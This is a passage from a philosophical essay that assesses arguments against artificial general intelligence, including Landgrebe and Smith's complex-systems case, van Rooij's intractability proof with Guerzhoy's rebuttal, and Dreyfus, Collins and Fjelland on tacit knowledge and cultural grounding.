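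Besides, whether tomorrow's data resemble yesterday's depends partly on how we describe them. By round 100 of Peters's gamble, the amounts of money look nothing like those in round 1. A program that had learned by what factor wealth changes would do as well as ever, while one that had learned only which amounts are common would be useless. A learner therefore needs to find only something that stays the same, and Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that there is nothing for it to find.

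In 1989 mathematicians proved that neural networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region as closely as one likes. Some people infer that a large enough network could do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on finite data will find them. It also covers only fixed functions, and they doubt that intelligence is one. Simon is more impressed by the theorem, since it means that neural networks are a very general tool. Simon is right too, but only their objection bears on whether builders will find the weights.

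To their credit, Landgrebe and Smith also make a prediction. They expect that if researchers keep testing machines on fresh data from changing conditions, the machines will be unable to cope with token sequences absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long question someone types into a chatbot is a sequence nobody has written before, and chatbots answer many such questions correctly. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, but for the prediction to be a fair test, they would have to define that novelty before seeing the results.

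### Does the model have to be exact?

The answer depends largely on how good the model has to be. Nobody can predict exactly what a given person will say, but an engineer might not need to. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport accuses Landgrebe and Smith of demanding perfection. They say, for example, that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. Rapaport points out that human drivers don't have it, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. He also borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who doesn't apply the laws of mechanics to each atom of gas in the balloon and would only be distracted by the extra information.

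Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for a perfect model, and their definition supports them. According to *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), they call a model adequate if its errors make no difference to its intended purpose. But this definition makes their argument harder to defend. They are probably right that nobody will obtain an almost exact model of a human brain, but engineers may not need one. Engineers do need an adequate model, and the difficulty of exact prediction doesn't show that they can't obtain it. To show that, Landgrebe and Smith would have to establish that every approximation falls short of what intelligence requires.

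Approximations sometimes work very well. No general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another by gravity, and their motion can be chaotic. Simon notes that NASA has nevertheless brought samples back from an asteroid 200 million miles away and changed the course of another by hitting it with a spacecraft. He admits that this is an easier problem than modelling the weather or the stock market, because the bodies stay the same. For the sake of argument, he grants that there are complex systems nobody can model well enough, and disputes the other steps.

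Simon distinguishes between copying a particular mind and making another mind of the same general kind. Meteorologists can't predict which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, engineers might be unable to predict what Simon would choose in a difficult case but still be able to build a machine that chooses as sensibly as he does. He compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that musicians used even though it could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. Rapaport similarly says that there is no "generic brain" to copy. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it.

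The hurricane example shows that step 2 of the argument conflates two different claims, "nobody can predict this system" and "nobody can make a system like this." It doesn't prove that engineers can build such a machine.

Simon also asks what it means for people to cope with complex systems. Nobody knows whether it will be raining on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If coping means controlling events as well as someone with an adequate model could, then people don't cope. If it means muddling through, computers may be able to do that too, and computer models are probably the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that Simon has refuted an argument of his own making. They agree that this argument is flawed but still think people have an ability to deal with new situations that no computer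 has.

Landgrebe and Smith argue for step 3 partly on the grounds that a program running on a computer is a process in a logic system, so it can only ever be a model of a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses what a model is made of with what it is a model of. A map of the Alps can be accurate even though paper is flat. He adds in his review that artificial neural networks have many of the seven features, at least during training. For example, their weights keep changing, and two training runs that start from slightly different weights may settle on quite different ones. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a computer may produce output like that of a complex system without being one. That may well be true, but whether a machine could *outperform* people depends only on its output.

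### Impossible, or only unobtainable?

Landgrebe and Smith say their conclusion states a mathematical impossibility, like that of a program that solves the halting problem. Rapaport replies that impossibility has been proved for the halting problem but not for intelligence. He thinks they conflate two claims. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is that no such method can exist. Most of their evidence supports only the first, since a large part of the book explains why particular methods don't work.

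They get from the first claim to the second by arguing that a new method would need a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport is not convinced by this appeal to authority. He replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. He also doubts that the book surveys every existing method. According to the book, there are three types of computable mathematical logic, but he names three more, including one that researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for about forty years.

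The book's comparison of artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine is also too strong. A perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people are physical systems that obey those laws, so human intelligence can't break them.

Their 2026 paper says that Deutsch's principle (that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system), even if true, helps only someone who already has the equations and the starting state. In quantum mechanics, the operator U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) determines how a closed system evolves over a time t, where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy. To use this for a brain, scientists would need to know H and the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings the brain keeps exchanging energy and information with. Even at a billion particles a second,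 measuring them all would take about three billion years, and the brain would change in the meantime.

This is a convincing reason not to expect an atom-by-atom simulation of a brain. It doesn't rule out a coarser one, and Chalmers's argument for emulation needs only approximate patterns of behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history, and would not give anyone a predictive model of an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated didn't have such a model either. If engineers had an exact simulation of Einstein's brain, with suitable inputs, they would have a machine as good at physics as Einstein, even if it couldn't predict the weather.

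They conclude that simulation may be possible in principle despite the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. In this report's terms, they are claiming an epistemological limit on the builders. According to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith had made the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence was not "even in principle achievable" by a machine.

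I doubt that they have simply changed their minds. The book already said that complex systems obey the laws of physics and only exceed "our mathematical modelling abilities", and the 2026 paper still says that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence. They seem to think that the human mind will never be capable of the mathematics needed to model such systems. In reply to Rapaport, they suggested that this limit probably lies in human biology. If so, it would follow that no machine that needs such a model will ever achieve general intelligence, but not that such a machine is impossible in principle, just as radios are possible even though a dog will never build one.

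Fjelland accepts their argument that computers will never have general intelligence. He adds that Chalmers overlooks the difference between a machine and an organism, since nobody can model even an archaeon, a single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact. But Chalmers uses "machine" for any system of parts that obey laws, so an archaeon is a machine in his sense whether or not anyone can model it.

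Fjelland rejects the book's title, however. He thinks computers may come to rule the world without being intelligent, because people who rely on them lose their own skills. He describes a pilot who took over from the autopilot when his plane was about to stall, and pulled the control lever when he should have pushed it. The crash killed everyone on board. If enough people lost enough skills, machines could surpass people in many areas without getting any better, whether or not anyone can model a brain.

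### Minds that nobody modelled

Evolution is a problem for the view that intelligence requires a model, because it produced crows and people without a model of either. Landgrebe and Smith don't deny this, or that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children. They argue that people can't *engineer* intelligence without a model, and that nobody could engineer an evolutionary process either, because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works.

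But farmers bred wheat, dogs and racing pigeons long before anyone knew about genes, by keeping the plants and animals they liked best and breeding from those. Training a neural network is more like this than like designing a bridge, because nobody has to understand the finished network beforehand. Rapaport makes the related point that people have built a great many steam engines, which are one of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of something nobody can fully analyse.

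Evolution's success shows that step 2 is false as a general rule, so Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why training, in particular, must fail. It doesn't show that people could repeat that success in a reasonable time, and breeding has limits too.

Their reason is that training relies on the past. But people also learn only from the past. A woman who moves from Lima to Oslo has never seen a Norwegian winter, but she copes because much of what she knows still holds there. Objects fall, shops charge money, and people who slip on the ice are grateful for help. She learned some of this herself and inherited the rest from ancestors whom natural selection had also "trained" only on the past. If a changing world made past experience useless, she would be as helpless as any machine.

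Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to such processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. I think this accurately describes something people can do, or at least how it feels, but it doesn't explain how they do it. If a brain shaped entirely by the past can handle new situations, then the past must contain something that prepares it for them. A machine might fail to extract this from its training data, but the general statistics of changing processes apply to brains and machines alike, so Landgrebe and Smith would have to say what the brain does differently to show that a machine must fail.

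### A proof that learning takes too long

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that builders can draw as many examples as they like from a fixed distribution, an assumption Landgrebe and Smith would reject. They claim to prove that builders would fail even then. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under highly idealised conditions. Since a problem too hard for her would be at least as hard for real engineers, they take their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data.

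Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning. Each example is a pair (s, b), in which s is a situation and b is what a human did in it. Ingenia has a way of drawing such pairs from a distribution D, and a number K that limits how long her program may be. She has to find a program A, no longer than K, such that

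Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is drawn at random, B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ contains the ones that would be suitably human-like in situation s, and n measures the size of the situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is her chance of success if she picks a behaviour at random. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, for example, it is 5%.

The task sounds easy because her program only has to beat random choice by a margin ε(n). This margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. With d = 2 and n = 100, a margin of one in ten thousand would be enough. She doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as her chance of finding one, δ(n), meets the same kind of limit.

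The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in a feasible amount of time for every D. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online magazine about Dutch language and literature, reports that van Rooij described the problem in a talk as NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for NP-hard problems exists, though nobody has proved it. A method is fast if its number of steps grows no quicker than some fixed power of n. With n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

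The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is already known to be intractable. The input is a set of samples from a distribution of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of zeros and ones and y is a single zero or one. The task is to decide whether some short, efficient program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

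If Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning, she could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if x were a situation and y a human's behaviour. If a perfect program exists, her method should find a program that does better than chance, and she can check this on fresh samples. If her method keeps failing, probably no perfect program exists. Either way she would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and since that is supposed to be infeasible, she has no such method.

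### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

Guerzhoy finds the flaw in how van Rooij and colleagues use D. They introduce D as the distribution of what humans do in various situations, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method that learns human behaviour might be useless on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof fails.

If we let D be any such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program could do. Computer scientists have known that since the 1980s. It doesn't follow that human behaviour is unlearnable, because a fast method could learn human behaviour without being able to learn everything else.

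Guerzhoy shows that the argument proves too much, because nothing in it is specific to human behaviour. If we replaced "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition, the same proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. In case they only got lucky with a hard problem, Guerzhoy also considers the simpler task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that learning this task is intractable too.

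Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players mostly move their pieces according to the rules, and people rarely write strings of random letters. A learning method can use such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns to others before it has seen any data. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same small features everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. Children presumably have helpful inductive biases too, since they learn to behave like humans within a few years, from far fewer examples than 2ⁿ. The Neerlandistiek report says the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias is such an assumption.

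Van Rooij defends the result by pointing out that the distribution D isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate the samples quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows countless distributions that have nothing to do with people. For example, a computer can quickly compute a cryptographic hash function, but nobody knows how to recover the input from the output. He cites such functions as unlearnable examples that nobody has shown to occur naturally in human behaviour.

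A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out such functions, at least with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes some hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that the function may be much easier to learn if the data include the person's working, and that if people only ever carry out algorithms that somebody has already written down, a machine could learn them from the written version. Some cases would still be impossible for any machine to learn, such as messages that someone has encrypted with a secret random key used only once. But nobody else could predict those messages either, so a machine wouldn't need to predict them to be as intelligent as a human.

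Guerzhoy's objection seems to me to succeed. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. It is possible that no one will ever find the right inductive biases. But to prove this, someone would need a mathematical description of human behaviour that was precise enough to show that it is one of the hard cases, and there is no such description. (If Landgrebe and Smith are right, there never will be, so their argument would make this kind of proof unobtainable too.)

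The public claims go well beyond the disputed theorem. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, van Rooij says that it is "impossible" to create artificial general intelligence with human-level cognition, and that there will never be enough computing power to do it by machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues also infer that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys". An intractability result doesn't support that, since the travelling salesman problem is also intractable and delivery companies still find good routes every day.

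The theorem also covers only machines that learn from examples of what humans do. A machine that surpassed people would have to do things no human has done, so imitation alone would be an odd way to train it. Chess programs have learned to beat every human player by playing against themselves, without seeing any human games. But the rules of chess determine who has won, and most of what people do has no such rules, so a machine may have to learn those things from people.

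## Why would knowledge depend on a history and a culture?

Several philosophers think that much of human knowledge depends on having a body, a childhood and neighbours. Cultural grounding is the dependence of someone's knowledge on a history, a language community and shared practices. If machines can't have this grounding, they may never know some of the things people know, however cleverly engineers build them.

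The best-known version of the argument comes from Hubert Dreyfus. According to Fjelland's *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired Dreyfus as a consultant in 1964. The leaders of its AI project thought his report was nonsense and didn't want to publish it, but it became the most requested report in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a critique of the assumptions behind AI research. The two assumptions that matter most here concern rules and facts.

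### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus describes an "epistemological assumption" that rules can describe all behaviour that isn't arbitrary, and that a computer can use these rules to reproduce the behaviour. People needn't follow the rules themselves, just as planets don't solve the equations that astronomers use to describe their orbits. Researchers who make this assumption think that somebody could describe a dinner party in much the same way, and then program a computer to take part in one.

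Dreyfus objects that someone also has to recognise when a rule applies. Suppose a restaurant has the rule that waiters clear a plate when the guest has finished. A waiter has to know when that is, so the manager adds that guests who have finished lay their knife and fork side by side. But a guest may also lay them like that to answer the phone, so the waiter needs another rule for recognising this case, and so on. If he needed a rule for applying every rule, he would never clear a plate, so at some point he must see what to do without one.

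Dreyfus takes this regress from Ludwig Wittgenstein. AI researchers need it to stop somewhere too, and Dreyfus thinks they stop it by making the ontological assumption that everything essential to intelligent behaviour consists of definite, independent facts. If so, a computer could take in these facts without interpreting them and apply its rules. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, estimated that a machine would need about 100,000 pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He suggested that anyone who doubted this multiply the figures by ten.

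Dreyfus thinks the main problem is that facts can't be understood in isolation, rather than that there are so many of them. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, had treated "being at home" as the physical state of being inside one's house. But a woman can be at home while she sits in the garden, and she isn't yet at home in a house she owns but hasn't moved her furniture into. Even recognising a chair requires understanding how people sit, that they get tired and what furniture is for, and these facts aren't isolated either.

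The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could reliably translate the sentence "The box was in the pen". In his story a boy is looking for his toy box, and readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a fountain pen. Minsky suggested giving the computer facts about sizes. Dreyfus replies that if someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the box may well be in a fountain pen. The computer therefore has to recognise the situation before it can use the facts about sizes.

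Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote an early chatbot, proposed starting from the widest situation, the culture that speakers share. Dreyfus doubts that anyone could describe this culture to a computer, because people take most of it for granted and could pick out its important features only by relying on concerns that the computer lacks.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To behave intelligently, one has to recognise which facts matter in a situation and what they mean there.
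2. A computer that applies rules to separate facts can recognise a situation only from facts about it.
3. Which of these facts matter depends on a wider situation, which the computer has to recognise in turn.
4. No facts have the same importance and meaning in every situation, so the computer has nowhere to start.
5. So a computer of this kind can't behave intelligently in general.

People escape the regress because they are already in a situation. Here Dreyfus follows Martin Heidegger, who argued in *Being and Time* (1927) that people mostly encounter things as equipment for doing something. One of Heidegger's examples is the direction indicator on a car. A pedestrian who sees it waits at the kerb, without first noticing a coloured object and then working out its meaning. She can do this because she is familiar with streets, cars and traffic rules, and because she wants to avoid being hit.

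Dreyfus borrows another example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A man who bets on horses reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother died yesterday, and immediately suspects that the jockey will ride badly. He doesn't even consider whether the jockey's second cousin has become a dogcatcher. A computer that stored both facts would have to check whether each was relevant to the race.

A modern computer can check a million facts very quickly, but facts often matter only in combination. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs and 170 quadrillion groups of three. At a billion checks a second, checking every pair would take about eight minutes, but checking every group of three would take more than five years, which is too long for most practical decisions.

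### What if the machine learns?

Dreyfus attacked programs whose rules and facts researchers had written by hand. He compared the intelligence these researchers hoped for to Athena, who sprang fully grown from the head of Zeus. He left open whether a computer could start with a few fixed responses, as a baby does, and learn the rest. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, suggested a more accurate title for Dreyfus's book: "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do".

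Dreyfus doubted that learning would solve the problem. If a child's responses stay fixed, they can't explain how flexible adults are. If the child interprets facts in the light of the situation from the start, we have assumed the ability we wanted to explain. But this argument leaves out the possibility that the ability grows gradually. A toddler may wave whenever an adult waves, and later wave only when somebody is leaving. She has become a little more sensitive to the situation without anyone giving her a definition of leaving.

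A trained neural network doesn't fit premise 2 either. Training has made it respond to details that made a difference in past examples and ignore most others, without searching a list of facts about pens or looking up a rule for which ones matter. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for adding and multiplying numbers, not about pens and boxes.

Dreyfus himself relied on this kind of distinction. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics and chemistry of the nervous system, but objected that this was not what Minsky meant by processing information. So his argument does not rule out an intelligent computer whose builders have never analysed the human world into facts.

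### Prejudice, practice and skill

A machine that learns might still lack what people get from growing up in a culture. Hans-Georg Gadamer, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Michael Polanyi each described something people get this way, though they wrote mainly about human beings.

Gadamer, a student of Heidegger, argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that understanding always begins with prejudices, by which he meant judgements we make before examining everything relevant. We inherit them from a tradition, and he thought many of them were true and useful. Someone who reads the parable of the good Samaritan today probably expects the Samaritan to help the wounded man, because in modern English a Samaritan *is* a helpful person. The first listeners would have been surprised, since Jews and Samaritans were generally on bad terms, and a modern reader who doesn't feel that surprise misses much of the point.

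A reader can correct a mistaken expectation by reading some history. But to understand the history book, she relies on other expectations, such as those about what its words mean and whether historians usually tell the truth. She can question any of these, but not all at once, because she would have nothing left to understand with. Gadamer concluded that people always understand things from within some tradition.

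Learning algorithms likewise need an inductive bias to draw any conclusion that goes beyond their examples. So a machine that understands texts has to start from some assumptions, but Gadamer gives no reason why these couldn't come from our tradition.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil whose teacher has taught him to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. He does well until he reaches 1,000, and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. Perhaps he understands "add two" as we would understand "add two up to 1,000 and four up to 2,000". The teacher could give him another rule to explain the first one, but he could misunderstand that too. (Kripke developed his example of "quus" from this part of the book.)

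Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule is ultimately a practice, something people do without interpreting anything. People walk in the direction a signpost points because they have learned to use signposts. Philosophers disagree about whether such a practice has to involve others. On Kripke's reading, it makes sense to speak of someone following a rule only where a community could correct them. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker read Wittgenstein as requiring only a regular practice, which a castaway could have on her own. If they are right, a machine might not need a community at all. Even if it does need one that could correct it, as Kripke's reading implies, people already correct machines quite often.

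Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Fjelland repeats his example of a cyclist. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and so travels along a series of small curves. For a given angle of lean, the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. In symbols, a rider who leans at an angle θ and travels at speed v keeps her balance on a curve of radius

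r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If she leans by 5 degrees at 3 metres a second, the radius is about 10.5 metres, and at 6 metres a second it is about 42 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this, and it wouldn't make them better at cycling. Polanyi thought that scientists rely on skills of this kind too. Physicists learn to do experiments from other physicists, because textbooks are not enough.

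But an engineer may be able to state what a cyclist can't, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. A machine can also acquire knowledge that nobody has stated, so it may be able to learn what people can't put into words. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, handles tacit knowledge, since expert players often rely on intuition and can say little more about a position than that it has good shape.

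### Lasers, bicycles and greetings

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why people haven't stated it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. They may want to keep it secret, not know what the other person needs to hear, or not have noticed that it matters. Collins found an example in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser that Canadian researchers had announced in 1970. None of the builders he spoke to had succeeded by using published descriptions alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with somebody who already had a working laser.

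The layout was part of the reason. The laser needed a sudden burst of current from a capacitor, and the wires between the capacitor and the electrodes had to be short, because a long wire makes the current rise more slowly. At first the builders didn't know this, but those who copied the layout of a working laser got short wires anyway. Someone who worked from a circuit diagram, which doesn't show the lengths of the wires, might put the capacitor wherever there was room. Physicists later understood the reason and could write it down, so the knowledge was no longer tacit.

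So people can pass on knowledge they don't know they have. But a robot that copied every dimension of a working laser would have reproduced the short wires too.

Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on how human bodies and brains work. In *Bicycling on the Moon* (2007), Collins argues that cyclists can't balance by following a formula for balancing because they can't calculate fast enough. They might have time where gravity is weaker, because they would fall more slowly. The Moon's gravity is about a sixth as strong as Earth's, so a bicycle there would take about 2.4 times as long to topple. That probably still isn't long enough, but a rider on a small asteroid might manage. The difficulty comes from the slowness of human brains, so a faster machine needn't have it.

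Collective tacit knowledge is the kind that Collins considers a serious problem for machines. To ride in traffic, a cyclist who can balance perfectly still has to judge whether a driver who catches her eye is letting her go first, and whether people in this city stop at red lights when the street is empty. Such conventions differ from place to place and change without anyone deciding to change them. Collins thinks this knowledge belongs to a society as a whole, and that individuals keep up with it by taking part in the society's life.

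Collins and Thorne (2026) draw a related contrast between two kinds of action in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. In a mimeomorphic action, such as a salute, anyone who repeats the movement repeats the action. In a polimorphic action, such as a greeting, the right movements depend on the social context. A man who shakes a colleague's hand in the morning and says how lovely it is to see her has greeted her, but if he does the same every time they pass in the corridor, she will think he is joking or unwell. A machine that can only repeat movements can therefore salute but not greet people.

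Collins and Dreyfus disagreed about how much of a body someone needs to acquire a culture. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Madeleine, a woman born blind and with cerebral palsy. She had never used her hands and had learned about the world largely from people who read to her, but she was highly intelligent and spoke fluently. Collins took this to show that conversation can give someone a culture even if she has done very little with her body. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a body with feelings, and that other people could move it around in the world. Her case makes it more plausible that a machine could learn a culture without hands or legs, but it can't show that a machine could do so without any body.

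Having a body is not enough to absorb a culture either. Dogs grow up in human families and have many of the same needs, but they never learn to gossip. Collins infers that human beings have a special ability to absorb a culture, though he doesn't claim to know how it works. Until somebody knows, it is hard to be confident either way about whether a machine could have this ability.

### Fjelland's case that computers are not in the world

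Fjelland thinks that Dreyfus's argument survives the arrival of neural networks. AlphaGo may handle tacit knowledge, but only in the idealised world of a board game. The human world, in which people grow up, act and understand one another, is a different matter. One can put his argument like this:

1. Human-like intelligence requires an understanding of causes and of other people.
2. Only someone who acts in the world and belongs to a culture can have this understanding.
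3. Computers don't act in the world or belong to a culture.
4. So computers can't have human-like intelligence.

The part about causes starts from a fact about probability. If smoking causes lung cancer, then cancer is more common among smokers than among other people:

P(cancer | smokes) > P(cancer | doesn't smoke).

But it follows that smoking is also more common among people with cancer than among people without it, so the inequality can't show which causes the other. Fjelland argues that people have to intervene to find out, for example by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect disappears. He thinks computers can't do this because they have no bodies.

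His own best example shows how much one can learn without intervening. In the middle of the nineteenth century, the London physician John Snow compared deaths from cholera in households that got their water from different companies. Fjelland gives these figures:

| Water company | Deaths per 10,000 households |
| --- | --- |
| Southwark and Vauxhall, which drew water from a polluted part of the Thames | 315 |
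| Lambeth | 37 |
| Rest of London | 59 |

Snow hadn't decided which company supplied which house, and in many streets next-door neighbours had different suppliers, so he could compare people who otherwise lived in much the same way. Fjelland also mentions that Snow later had a suspect pump closed and the epidemic ended. But Snow admitted that the outbreak was already declining, so the comparison between neighbours was the better evidence.

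Someone who has suitable records and knows enough about how they were made can therefore learn about some causes without touching anything. Computers can also intervene. A computer that controls a robot arm can push a cup off a table and record what happens. Its experience of cups would be much narrower than ours, but that is a difference of degree.

Fjelland's example about other people is a story by the writer Theodore Roszak. A conscientious psychiatrist has a waiting room full of patients. Some have terrible nightmares, some think of suicide, and some are convinced that people are watching them and mean to hurt them. He does his best, but they all get worse. Roszak then reveals that the office is in Buchenwald and the patients are prisoners in the concentration camp.

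The story reminds us that we can't understand people without knowing their situation. But one sentence about their situation is enough to change how we see the patients, even though hardly any of Roszak's readers have been prisoners in a concentration camp. Fjelland accepts that we can't fully understand people whose situation is very different from anything we have experienced, but says we can understand them to some degree because we are in the world too. That may be true, but the story shows only that we need to know about the situation.

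Fjelland also talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several prizes. When he asked whose hand he would be holding if he shook the chatbot's hand, it gave the right answer and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why it was dumb. This was a fair criticism of Mitsuku but a poor basis for predictions about later machines. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, he argues more generally that a computer isn't in the world and so can't, in principle, distinguish an object from a representation of it. He concludes that chatbots like ChatGPT will always be unreliable.

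Fjelland says that general AI is impossible in principle. But he also says that computers will never acquire human-like intelligence *as long as* they don't grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. This second claim gives no reason to think that computers can't do these things, just as a girl who won't learn to swim as long as she stays out of the water may still be able to get in.

### Does a machine have to be human to belong?

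The arguments about grounding can support three claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What would follow for machines | Who accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human knowledge arises in a culture | They have to get much of what they know from people | All of the authors above |
| Only a member of the culture can have the knowledge | They have to join the culture | Fjelland, and Collins for collective tacit knowledge |
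| Only humans can be members | They can never have the knowledge | Fjelland, if he means "in principle" literally |

Much of what we know arose in a culture, but that doesn't limit who can have the knowledge afterwards. Mathematicians in India developed the decimal numerals, and a child in Oslo can use them without knowing anything about India. Similarly, a machine might use knowledge it could never have produced by itself.

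If some of a culture's knowledge is available only to its members, surpassing humans in all areas is much harder for machines. Such a limit is plausible for greetings and jokes, which change too quickly for anyone to learn them from a manual, but less plausible for all of a culture's knowledge. Classicists understand many of Cicero's jokes without having lived among Romans. Either they don't need to be members of Roman society to do so, or reading can make someone enough of a member. If reading is enough, a machine might also qualify, depending on what it can learn from texts.

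Where full membership is necessary, builders would have to let machines take part in people's lives, perhaps for years, and the machines would have to be able to learn from it. That may turn out to be too slow or too difficult. Machines might then fail to surpass people in some areas, where they would be like foreigners who never quite learn when to shake hands. But people can overcome this obstacle if they find a way for machines to join in.

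The barrier would be permanent only if humans alone could belong to a culture. That is a metaphysical claim, and none of the evidence about lasers, traffic or greetings supports it. Fjelland needs it to conclude that general AI is impossible in principle, but he argues only that computers are currently outside our world. Collins and Thorne don't make the claim. They say that neural networks are much closer to being embedded in human societies than earlier AI was, though they are not yet fully embedded, and that future developments could undermine their own arguments.

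Dreyfus objects to digital computers rather than to all artificial agents. In the preface to Dreyfus's book, the computer scientist Anthony Oettinger quotes him as saying that one could in principle construct an artificial agent with a body, from components "sufficiently like those which make up a human being". Dreyfus argues that human needs are indefinite until something satisfies them. For example, a man who falls in love discovers that he needs a particular woman, although he didn't need her in particular before. Dreyfus thinks a digital machine can't simulate such a need, because it is always in a definite state.

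But something can be indefinite even if all its parts are definite. A poem may be ambiguous even though every letter in it is definite. If a computer could simulate a nervous system, as Dreyfus accepts, a simulated man in a suitable simulated world should go through the same uncertain search, although the computer would be in a definite state at every step.

People normally acquire a Parisian's abilities through a history in Paris, but that history doesn't seem to be necessary for using them. An exact copy of a Parisian, built molecule by molecule this morning, would have no childhood, but it would argue, flirt and cross the road just as the original does. One might still say that a member of a culture must have lived through its history. Some theories of reference imply that the copy's words would at first mean nothing, though its neighbours would have no trouble talking to it.

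Finally, membership may depend on whether the other members accept the newcomer. A woman can become a godmother only if a family chooses her, however good she would be at it. If people always refused to accept machines as members of their societies, machines could not do anything that requires such acceptance. This would be a real limit, but people would have imposed it and could change their minds.

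## Can a machine acquire that grounding from what humans have written and done?

Classicists learn most of what they know about Rome from texts, and a machine might learn about people the same way. Developers train LLMs on a large part of what people have written, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. But writers leave out much of what they expect their readers to already know, so a machine might also have to act in the world, or spend time among people who could correct it.

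### A library that answers questions

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is a mistake to see LLMs as intelligent agents in the making. They compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A buyer who knows the price of copper, for example, doesn't need most of what miners and manufacturers know about it. Similarly, someone who asks an LLM to write a job application draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote, and on the work of the people whose ratings of answers the developers used in training.

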